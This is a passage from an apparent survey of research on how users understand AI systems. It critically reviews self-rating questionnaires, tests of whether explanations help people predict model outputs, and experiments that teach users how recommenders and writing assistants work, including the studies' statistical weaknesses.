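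The participants' own experience shows where some of their analogies fail. In a good team of experts, an engineer will often notice that the manager's figures make no sense, but one participant reported that an agent's error could feed into the next agent's work and grow worse. Others had seen agents get stuck in unproductive loops until somebody noticed. The comparison with software functions also fails, because several participants found the agents' behaviour unpredictable, and more so as the number of agents increased. People can evidently describe a system with an analogy that they know from experience is misleading, so an interviewer who records only the analogy will miss part of what they know.

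The interviews by Naik and colleagues show what experienced users think and worry about. Even these users, most of them in technical roles, wanted to see more of how agents affected one another, and one described many agents as black boxes. The researchers did not aim to test whether participants were right, and there were too many different systems to apply a single standard. It remains unknown whether participants could predict what a given team of agents would do with a new task.

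### How well people rate their own understanding

Interviews take time, so researchers who want to compare many users often ask for ratings instead. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire for this in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Users rate how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", and whether the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and lets them judge when to trust the system. The questionnaire measures explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand.

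They checked the scale carefully, but only as a measure of that feeling. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI judged whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and most statements passed. Responses were also consistent across the items, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, computer forecasts of hurricanes and how phones find directions. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test was fairly easy because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements.

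Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, and that good mental models lead to appropriate trust and better performance, so they propose separate measures for each step. A study that concludes from high satisfaction that users understand the system assumes the first step. That assumption can be wrong, since the bank clerk may find her written rationale clear, complete and useful even though it would fit an approved application equally well.

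A single self-rating can also overstate how well a person understands a system. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain in writing how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell. People had mistaken their familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it worked, and noticed only when they had to write the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and co-authors reported in 2021 that it also affects users of AI systems with explanations.

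The fluent clerk might rate her understanding of the loan model six out of seven. If her manager then asked her to write down how the model gets from the form to a rejection, she would find she couldn't say how much a year in the job is worth or what happens to the total, and she might lower her rating to three. The drop would show that her first rating was too high by her own later standard.

Writing an explanation would not make the second rating correct. Someone who predicts a system well could lower her rating only because she can't say how she does it. Another might write a fluent account of the wrong mechanism and keep a high rating, because nothing in the exercise shows her that the account is wrong.

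Self-report is direct evidence of what people believe about a system, the words they use for it and how sure they feel. To find out whether they are right, researchers have to compare their beliefs with how the system works. Tullio and colleagues did this for the list of inputs, but they did not ask anyone to predict the system's estimate. Asking for a prediction while the manager was out of the office could have challenged even the participant who believed she set the colour by remote control. If she did, the colour should stay the same while she was away, but the real system could not detect her absence and kept basing its estimate on the sensors in the empty room.

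## Prediction tests: can users say what the system will do?

Prediction tests consist of questions with a right or wrong answer, such as what colour the display would show while the manager was away. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed using both forward and counterfactual simulation to test whether people can predict what a machine learning model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed a procedure meant to distinguish between what people learn from explanations and what they would have known anyway. They report that no earlier study had done this.

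### From examples to a score

Their forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 inputs together with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. They put these examples away and predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the output on the same new inputs again, with no explanation in view.

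The effect of the explanations is the difference between the two scores:

gain = accuracy in step 4 − accuracy in step 2

Suppose the clerk predicts the loan model's output on 40 new applications and gets 24 right, or 60 per cent. After studying the explanations, she gets 30 right, or 75 per cent.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predict the model's output on the altered version. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original output. The test has no separate learning phase.

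In both versions, people must not see the explanation for the input they have to predict. If the clerk sees the weights for the application she is predicting, she only has to add them up. LIME displays often include the model's estimated probability for each answer, which reveals the output even more directly. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs whose explanations they had seen.

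The mix of test items also matters. If the model is usually right, a user who judges the cases well can score highly by giving her own answers instead of predicting the model's. Hase and Bansal therefore chose items on which the model was wrong half the time, with equal numbers of each kind of right and wrong output. Giving the true answer then scores 50 per cent, as does giving the same answer every time. In their counterfactual test, changing the input had an even chance of changing the output, so users could not do well by repeating the original output. However, a balanced test contains far more model errors than normal use, so a user's score on it does not show how often she could predict the model in her everyday work.

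The baseline in step 2 is necessary because people can predict a good deal without explanations. In this study, participants averaged 71 per cent accuracy on tabular data and 63 per cent on text before seeing any explanations. Testing them only afterwards would have made all of this accuracy look like an effect of the explanations.

In step 3, people study the same examples a second time, which could improve their predictions even if the explanations were useless. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but to be sure they would have needed another group that went through both rounds without explanations.

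### Five kinds of explanation, few gains

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They made over 2,100 predictions about the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on 81 and 83 per cent of their test data.

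Each participant saw one kind of explanation at a time. LIME gave the estimated weights of a few features. Anchor gave a rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. The prototype method showed a similar known case, and the decision boundary method edited the input step by step until the output changed. A composite explanation combined all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test, so both halves cover the same predictions.

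| Explanation (Hase and Bansal) | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME's gain on tables was 11.25 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 20, and the interval for the prototype method in the counterfactual test was about 1 to 18. Even these gains deserve some caution because the table contains twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold one of them would on average look significant if no explanation had any effect. But the intervals are so wide that the study could also have missed useful gains elsewhere, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

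LIME may have worked better on tables because the same fields appear in every case. Someone who learns that one field counts heavily can apply that to the next record, whereas the next film review will contain different words. For example, the network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after several words had changed. Anchor's rule was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and didn't help predict the new output. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

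Participants also rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On tabular data, the composite averaged 5.10, close to LIME's 5.36, although it had improved predictions by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated the explanation more highly. For tabular data, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A modest link is therefore possible. But studies that use satisfaction scales commonly assume that people who like an explanation have learned from it, and this result does not support that assumption.

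### Learning by changing the input

Some of these participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they made their predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave its 173 participants better conditions for learning. They could change an input as often as they liked within three minutes and see how the model responded, and they had less to remember because a test item followed every two training items.

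The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People manage this only about 60 per cent of the time, so they can't rely much on their own judgement. The researchers used a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a neural language model from Google. Both classified nearly 90 per cent of reviews correctly. Participants first guessed the model's output, then tried to reduce its confidence in that output by editing the review without changing the experience it described. During training, some groups saw highlighting on the words that an explanation method identified as important, but no group saw highlighting during the test. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

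None of the explanations made a significant difference to how well people guessed the output. For the linear model, people were right 54.5 per cent of the time when they saw the word weights and 53.1 per cent when they didn't, even though the weights are an exact account of how a linear model works. The estimated benefit lay between −2.1 and +6.7 percentage points, so a large one is unlikely. For BERT, people were right 56.4 per cent of the time with LIME and 57.1 per cent without any explanation.

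Editing produced a different result. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and its answers matched BERT's on 88 per cent of reviews. They showed one group the linear model's weights and the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer.

| On test reviews, with no explanation in view (BERT) | No explanation in training | Weights and word lists in training |
|---|---|---|
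| Correct guesses of the output (training and test) | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Average reduction in the model's confidence | 9.2 points | 23.6 points |
| Reviews on which the edit reversed the output | 12.4% | 31.6% |

These participants had learned which words pushed BERT towards "fake" or "genuine" and could apply this knowledge to new reviews after the lists were removed. They still could not predict how BERT would classify a whole review. Weld and Bansal pointed out this asymmetry between knowing how a change to the input affects the output and knowing the output itself.

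Seeing the linear model's weights helped people only slightly with editing. Those who had seen them reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant, but their reported interval of −0.2 to 6.0 includes zero, so the result is borderline.

### A good description, a wrong prediction

People may also be able to describe a system accurately without predicting its behavior well. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested both abilities in the same 124 people, none of whom had taken a course in AI. The system was an agent that had learned a simple strategy game by reinforcement learning, in which it controlled a tank and chose which object on the map to attack.

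For each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and then saw what it did. One group then saw maps highlighting the objects that most influenced the agent's estimates. Another saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent predicted from each possible attack. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of four principles.

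People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither, but they were not reliably better at predicting what the system would do. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions they had the lowest accuracy of all four groups, and the people with no explanation had the highest. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

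The researchers think that the combined explanation gave people too much to consider. At the sixth decision, one participant without explanations correctly predicted the target by picking the enemy object with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and how healthy the enemies were, and chose wrongly. The scoring may also have contributed to the contrast, because participants earned credit for writing that the agent prefers large and healthy targets, a general principle that could lead to a wrong prediction in a particular case.

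The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, which most people found odd. At the three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with the bars predicted better than both groups without them. The researchers picked out these three decisions after seeing the results, and explanations seemed to help in other situations. The study therefore does not establish that combined explanations generally harm prediction, but it gives reason to doubt that someone who describes a system well can also predict it.

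### Predicting a price and noticing that it is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger series of experiments, with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. All the participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model's predictions were identical across groups for all but one unusual apartment. For the other apartments, any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

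For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, and their error was the distance between their guess and the model's figure. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. They could have calculated the answer exactly from the formula on the screen, but most people evidently do not add up eight terms for every apartment. Showing people a model's complete formula can thus leave them worse at predicting its output than showing them no formula. Because the formula stayed in view, the good result for two features does not show what people would remember without it.

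After guessing the model's prediction, participants saw it and gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments, people with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better to accept its figures. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

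Seeing the weight on bathrooms apparently distracted people from the problem instead of alerting them to it. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those shown its formula were then better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. They may have noticed the odd layout while they were looking only at the apartment.

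This fits the theoretical result of Chen and colleagues, since people need to know about apartments, not the formula, to see that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home. A good score on a simulation test is therefore a poor guide to how well someone will decide with the model's help, and people need other evidence to learn where the model errs.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

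Because large language models can write their own explanations, it is more important to know whether such text helps people predict the models' behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Their 28 volunteers, all students with good English, saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. In the first phase, participants saw no explanations. In the second, they also saw either the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards.

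Participants also rated their confidence that they could work out the answer. With the explanations, their average rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

Two points are well within the range of chance. The study reports 100 questions for each of seven types of follow-up, or 700 predictions per phase, so the gain amounts to about 14 more right answers. If all predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference between the phases would be roughly

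√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. A 95 per cent interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. If the same people answered the same questions twice, a paired comparison would be more precise, but 14 extra right answers would be significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 answers had changed at all. Predictions by the same person, or about the same starting question, also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the real uncertainty larger than this simple estimate.

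The phase without explanations always came first, so even a clear improvement in accuracy could have come from practice or from a second look at the question. Confidence may have risen for the same reasons, although repetition alone seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than a point on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth's human results are too weak to support their conclusion that self-explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for language models. For one of the seven types, people's accuracy fell slightly.

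The participants' comments suggest that confidence may have risen so much further than accuracy because an explanation gives people a reason for their prediction, and they feel surer of it whether or not the reason is good. Some quoted a sentence from the explanation and applied it to the follow-up, which worked if GPT-4 used the same criterion again. One participant noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine the answer, and they found that such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

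Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between what people said and what they did. In the first apartment experiment, people with the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, but they followed those predictions no more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the rise that Hong and Roth measured.

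### When a language model makes the predictions

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language-model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Explanations seemed to help the models far more than they helped people. On average across the question sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 30 to 32 points and GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 16.

These figures are not comparable with the human gain of two points. People had to answer yes or no even if they had no idea. The judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as wrong. A judge could therefore gain many points just by answering more often. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that contained extra background facts:

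| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge (Hong and Roth) | Without explanation | With GPT-4's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 67.4% | 94.8% |
| Correct, counting refusals as wrong | 60.3% | 81.8% |
| Correct among the questions it answered | 89.4% | 86.3% |

The language-model judge scored more than 21 points higher overall with the explanation, but it was slightly less accurate on the questions it answered. If it had guessed at random instead of refusing, as people in effect had to, it would have scored about 77 per cent without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, a gain of about 8 points. On the questions that people also answered, its predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a human participant, at least on this task.

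In June 2026, the same researchers compared several forms of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). This time only a model, GPT-5 mini, made the predictions. It predicted how three small open-weight models (versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first one. Some explanations came from a feature attribution method, which changes parts of the input to see which affect the output most. The researchers put its results into words with a fixed template or had a language model rewrite them. The other explanations were the models' own rationales.

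| Explanation (Hong and Roth, June 2026) | Gain in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Model's justification after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
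| Most influential words, in a template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

The fluent rewriting helped much less than the stiff template that included a whole sentence, so readable prose does not guarantee useful content. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, also gained most from the step-by-step reasoning when it predicted what the Llama model would do.

But much of that gain may have had little to do with the particular model. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit carried over, presumably because the reasoning contained information about the passage that would help anyone answer questions on it. In one published example, the judge had to predict the answer to a question about when the Office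 of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the rationale, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This practically answers the question, much as the clerk's feature weights would reveal the output if she saw them for the application she was supposed to predict.

People may not show gains of the same size, and the explanations may rank differently for them. GPT-5 mini can process a long chain of reasoning without tiring or losing its place, whereas the people who watched the game-playing agent had trouble with two kinds of explanation at once. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match human thinking. Until someone repeats the comparison with human participants, it mainly shows which explanations contain information that a reader could use.

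### Is prediction the right test?

People can make correct predictions for reasons that have little to do with understanding the system. In the study of GPT-4, many participants expected it to give the same answer to a follow-up question as it had to the original. When the follow-up only strengthened or weakened a word such as "all" or "some", people were right 82 per cent of the time without an explanation. When GPT-4 had written a follow-up that changed the conditions to reverse the answer, they were right 36 per cent of the time without an explanation, well below chance, and only 40 per cent with one. How well people do by expecting the same answer depends mostly on which questions the researchers choose.

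Choosing test items carefully removes much of this problem. Hase and Bansal chose items so that users could not succeed by repeating the original output or giving the true answer. The June comparison adds another check: if an explanation helps just as much with a different model, users have learned nothing from it that is specific to the model it came from. A cue that still works after such checks can reasonably count as knowledge. For example, a user who notices that a model tends to label hotel reviews as fake when they mention "my family", and uses this to predict its labels for new reviews correctly, knows something true about the model. As with the surrogates that Young studied on calculators, a test can show how far the user's rule extends only within the range of inputs it includes.

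The opposite criticism is that prediction tests are too demanding. Arora and colleagues argue that people find it hard to simulate a model, especially after seeing a few examples, and may learn several of its associations without knowing how they combine. Their results support this, because a test based only on guesses would have missed what the group with the word lists had learned. Similarly, the physician who spotted the asthma problem could tell what was wrong with the pneumonia model without calculating any patient's risk.

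But both cases involve a more modest prediction. People who edited the reviews expected certain words to shift the output in a particular direction, and the model's response showed whether they were right. The physician's insight implied that the model would give a patient a lower risk if the record mentioned asthma, which anyone could check by changing that entry. People who score low on forward simulation may therefore still understand something about the model, so researchers should also ask them how changing an input would affect the output. Someone who can answer neither kind of question about new cases might still understand the system in some other sense, but nobody could distinguish this from procedural familiarity, even if she rated her confidence highly.

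## Experiments that teach users how the system works

In most of the prediction tests, people saw explanations of single outputs and had to work out the general rule for themselves. A lesson can give them the rule in advance, as Kieras and Bovair's diagram did for the control panel. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how an AI system works and what its limits are, so that they can better decide when to rely on it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to learn either how the system works or only how to use it.

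### Five days with a music recommender

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair. Listeners started a station by naming an artist. They could then adjust it by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, or telling AuPair to prefer or avoid music matching a description such as "garage rock".

Sixty-two people took part, and only one had any background in computer science. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty received another 15 minutes on how AuPair decides that two artists are similar, what it extracts from an audio file and where it gets its descriptive words. The researchers chose this material by going through every action a user could take and describing how the recommender would respond. Participants then used AuPair as they liked and returned on the fifth day.

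On the first and last days they answered the same six questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four actions. Participants chose the action they thought would work best and said how many of the four they had been able to rule out. The researchers scored the soundness of each person's mental model by adding up the six results:

soundness = sum of (correctness × confidence)

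Each of the six answers was scored by multiplying correctness (1 if right, −1 if wrong) by confidence (1 to 4), so total scores could range from −24 to +24. Four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would give 12 − 4 = 8. The questions resemble counterfactual simulation because they are about how an action would change the output. AuPair never displayed its reasoning, so on the fifth day people had to rely on what they remembered or had worked out.

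The group with the longer tutorial, which explained the mechanism, scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. Using AuPair had not taught the other group how it worked, but it had made them more confident. On the first day, they rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the longer-tutorial group. By the fifth day, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3. This is an example of procedural familiarity, since the two groups were now about equally confident although one still understood significantly less.

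It is less clear that better understanding led to better music. Kulesza and colleagues write in their abstract that people whose mental models improved most were significantly more likely to make the recommender work to their satisfaction, but their figures support this only weakly. Satisfaction with the playlists did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .129), and mental-model scores on the last day did not predict it (p = .272). Improvement in those scores between the first and last day came close to predicting satisfaction (p = .053) but accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation. Improvement was more clearly, though still weakly, related to whether people felt that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort (p = .041).

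The experiment did not assign people to improve, so even a strong relationship would not establish the cause. Someone who likes her station may explore it more and learn from that. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who made more adjustments improved more only in the group with the longer tutorial, where the correlation was .39, compared with .01 in the other group. But with groups of 30 and 32 people, the difference between these correlations is not statistically significant (p is about .13). Some of the measured improvement must also have been luck, because people could guess on the six-question test.

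### Nothing but the truth, or the whole truth

A human tutor taught the lesson on AuPair, but written explanations have to be short enough for people to read, so their designers must decide what to simplify and what to leave out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, treated these as separate choices. Soundness is how accurately an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it describes. If the bank clerk learns only that every extra 1,000 euros borrowed takes off 2 points, her explanation is sound but very incomplete. If she is told about all four fields but also that they count equally, it is more complete but unsound.

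Their new recommender first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched five artists the participant had named. It used those listeners' habits to find more artists. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, predicted which songs the participant would like.

Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it. One group received explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, another received explanations that were medium in both, and the other two received explanations that were high in one and low in the other. To make the explanations less sound, the researchers replaced the hundred trees with one tree that approximated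 them, or with a test on a single feature. To make them less complete, they showed fewer of the 15 similar listeners and left out the system's certainty about each song and a diagram of the whole process.

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were both sound and complete. Completeness mattered more than soundness, as people with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average, while those with sound but incomplete ones were among the worst. The true account of how songs were selected was complicated. People who received it spent much of their attention on it and looked at the diagram of the whole process only about half as often as the group with the simplified account. Most people who received medium explanations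 scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected these explanations to be the best compromise.

The most simplified explanations reduced trust. One participant could not see why they always listed loudness as the reason and never energy or anything else. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group that received these explanations. People in this group thought their explanations were incomplete as well as inaccurate, although the explanations were at least as complete as any other group's. They still understood the system fairly well and were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort. Oversimplification evidently harmed trust more than understanding here, but users who distrust an explanation may stop reading it.

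Each group had only four or five people and there were no significance tests, so these results are suggestions for further study. The scoring may also favour completeness, because people with a fuller set of sheets in front of them had more correct things to say. Even with a full list of the recommender's inputs, all 17 participants assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. The people who watched the interruptibility display had made the same mistake about the manager's calendar. Satisfaction with the recommendations was slightly lower among people who understood the system better, so this study does not support the link that the earlier one had suggested.

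### A lesson before a cover letter

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who know how a writing assistant works supervise it better. They used spelling mistakes for the test, which, unlike song choices, can be judged without knowing the user's taste. They recruited 48 people with little knowledge of such assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job.

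The assistant was a version of CoAuthor, a research platform, and used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023. When the writer pressed the Tab key, it offered up to five ways to continue the text. Before displaying these suggestions, the assistant had the model rewrite two of every five to add one spelling or grammar mistake to each. Writers could also steer the suggestions by typing into an Instruction Box.

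Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that added a structural one. It explained that a language model produces likely continuations and that the platform filters them before showing any. It also explained how the draft and the instructions affect the continuations. The researchers predicted that the second group would accept fewer faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer errors.

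People who watched the longer video answered 6.1 of 7 questions about the assistant correctly, compared with 5.2 in the other group, and 79 per cent knew about the filtering, compared with 21 per cent. These questions covered facts from the video, so the results show that people remembered the lesson, but not that they could predict what the assistant would suggest.

Contrary to the prediction, the writing software Grammarly found more errors in the structural group's letters than in the functional group's. The functional group's letters had about 1.6 errors per 100 words, or about five in a 300-word letter. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which would mean about two extra errors per letter if the two groups varied by similar amounts. The table shows how participants used the assistant. All p-values are two-sided, so three are double the one-sided values in the paper.

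| Measure (Rismani and colleagues) | Functional group | Structural group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions, per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | .41 |
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% | .51 |
| Characters deleted soon after acceptance, as a share of accepted text | 17% | 18% | .87 |
| Instructions, per 100 words | 2.8 | 2.4 | .73 |
| Share of the letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% | .61 |
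| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | .015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that had a mistake | 15% | 23% | .084 |
| "CoAuthor was easy to use" (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | .044 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the first five rows, which measure control over the writing. The structural group's instructions seemed somewhat more descriptive, but only in a few cases. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant differences.

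The structural group rated the assistant as easier to use. Because ease of use was one of five measures of people's experience, Rismani and colleagues set a stricter significance threshold of .01, which the difference did not meet even with their one-sided p-value of .022. Their abstract still presents the difference as a finding. This experiment does not establish it, but it may well be real, because the AuPair users who learned about the mechanism also favoured "easy to use" when choosing adjectives to describe the service.

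### How much weight the extra errors can bear

Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test for the errors in the letters. Such a test can detect a difference in only one direction, which researchers have to choose before they see the data. They had predicted the opposite of what they found, and a test in the predicted direction would have given a p-value of about .99. A result that contradicts the prediction needs a two-sided test, which gives p ≈ .025 from their figures (t = 2.316 with 46 degrees of freedom). The difference is still significant by the usual standard, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for its size runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the effect could be almost nothing or very large.

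The results on accepted mistakes come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran to explain the surprising result and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The groups also differed in native language, with 16 native English speakers among the 24 people in the functional group but only ten among the 24 in the structural group. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant (p = .073), and the difference in the share of accepted suggestions with a mistake became weaker still (p = .132). They adjusted only the results on accepted suggestions, not the errors that Grammarly counted. Participants typed about 60 per cent of each letter themselves, so some of those errors were probably their own, and these may depend even more on native language.

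The structural video was also about five minutes longer. Five people in that group gave the wrong answer when asked whether CoAuthor relies on AI at all, while everyone in the other group answered correctly. Interviews showed that the five did know the answer, and the researchers suspect that the video's length or the question's negative wording caused their mistakes. People who were less attentive after nine minutes of instruction might also have been worse at proofreading. An experiment with two videos of equal length could rule this out.

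A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite, with mistakes in 22 per cent of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11 per cent of those that the structural group accepted. The pilot was too small to overturn the result from the main experiment's 48 participants, but the reversal shows how much this measure can vary between small samples. The researchers also based the main experiment's sample size on the large difference in the pilot, so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

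### Overtrust or an irrelevant lesson

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much and checked it less. This is their interpretation, and their survey had no direct question about trust. Participants in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, giving average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5 when asked whether they were free of errors. General overtrust should also have led the structural group to accept more suggestions of every kind, but the small difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance. Choosing suggestions at random would have led to mistakes in 40 per cent of those accepted, so the structural group, at 23 per cent, was still avoiding many of the faulty ones.

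People who had learned that the platform filters the suggestions could have overtrusted them in a more specific way, by inferring that the filter removes mistakes. It removed only duplicates and blocked content, and the video did not cover the step that inserted the mistakes. In the terms of the 2013 study, the lesson was sound but incomplete on the one point that mattered for proofreading. Nobody asked participants whether they thought the filter removed mistakes.

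Alternatively, the lesson may have been irrelevant. A writer needs to know English to notice that a verb does not agree with its subject, and knowing where the sentence came from does not help. This would explain why the lesson did not improve proofreading, and it fits the finding that the groups did not differ in control. It does not explain why the structural group made more errors, but chance, the imbalance in native speakers and the longer video could together account for that. This explanation is more convincing than overtrust, which depends on a change in trust for which the experiment provides little evidence.

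### What a lesson can help people do

In the randomised comparisons of both the AuPair study and the cover-letter study, teaching users how the system works increased their knowledge but did not demonstrably improve the result, which was satisfaction with the music in the first study and the quality of the letter in the second. These findings are more alike than they first seem, when the AuPair study appears to show that such teaching helps and the cover-letter study that it does harm.

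The AuPair and cover-letter studies differ in how the lesson related to the task. AuPair's users had to steer a recommender, and their lesson covered how it responded to each control. Someone who knows that AuPair compares descriptive words can infer that "Merseybeat" will steer it more precisely than "oldies". The cover-letter lesson could have helped people write better instructions, but the researchers measured oversight mainly by whether people caught mistakes in English. This difference fits what Kieras and Bovair found with the control panel, where knowledge helped only if people could infer a step they needed from it.

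Two more experiments with language models fit this pattern. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 604 people to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the machine video explained how the models generate text. Participants then answered eight factual questions with the help of responses written by GPT-4o, some of which contradicted themselves. One response said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

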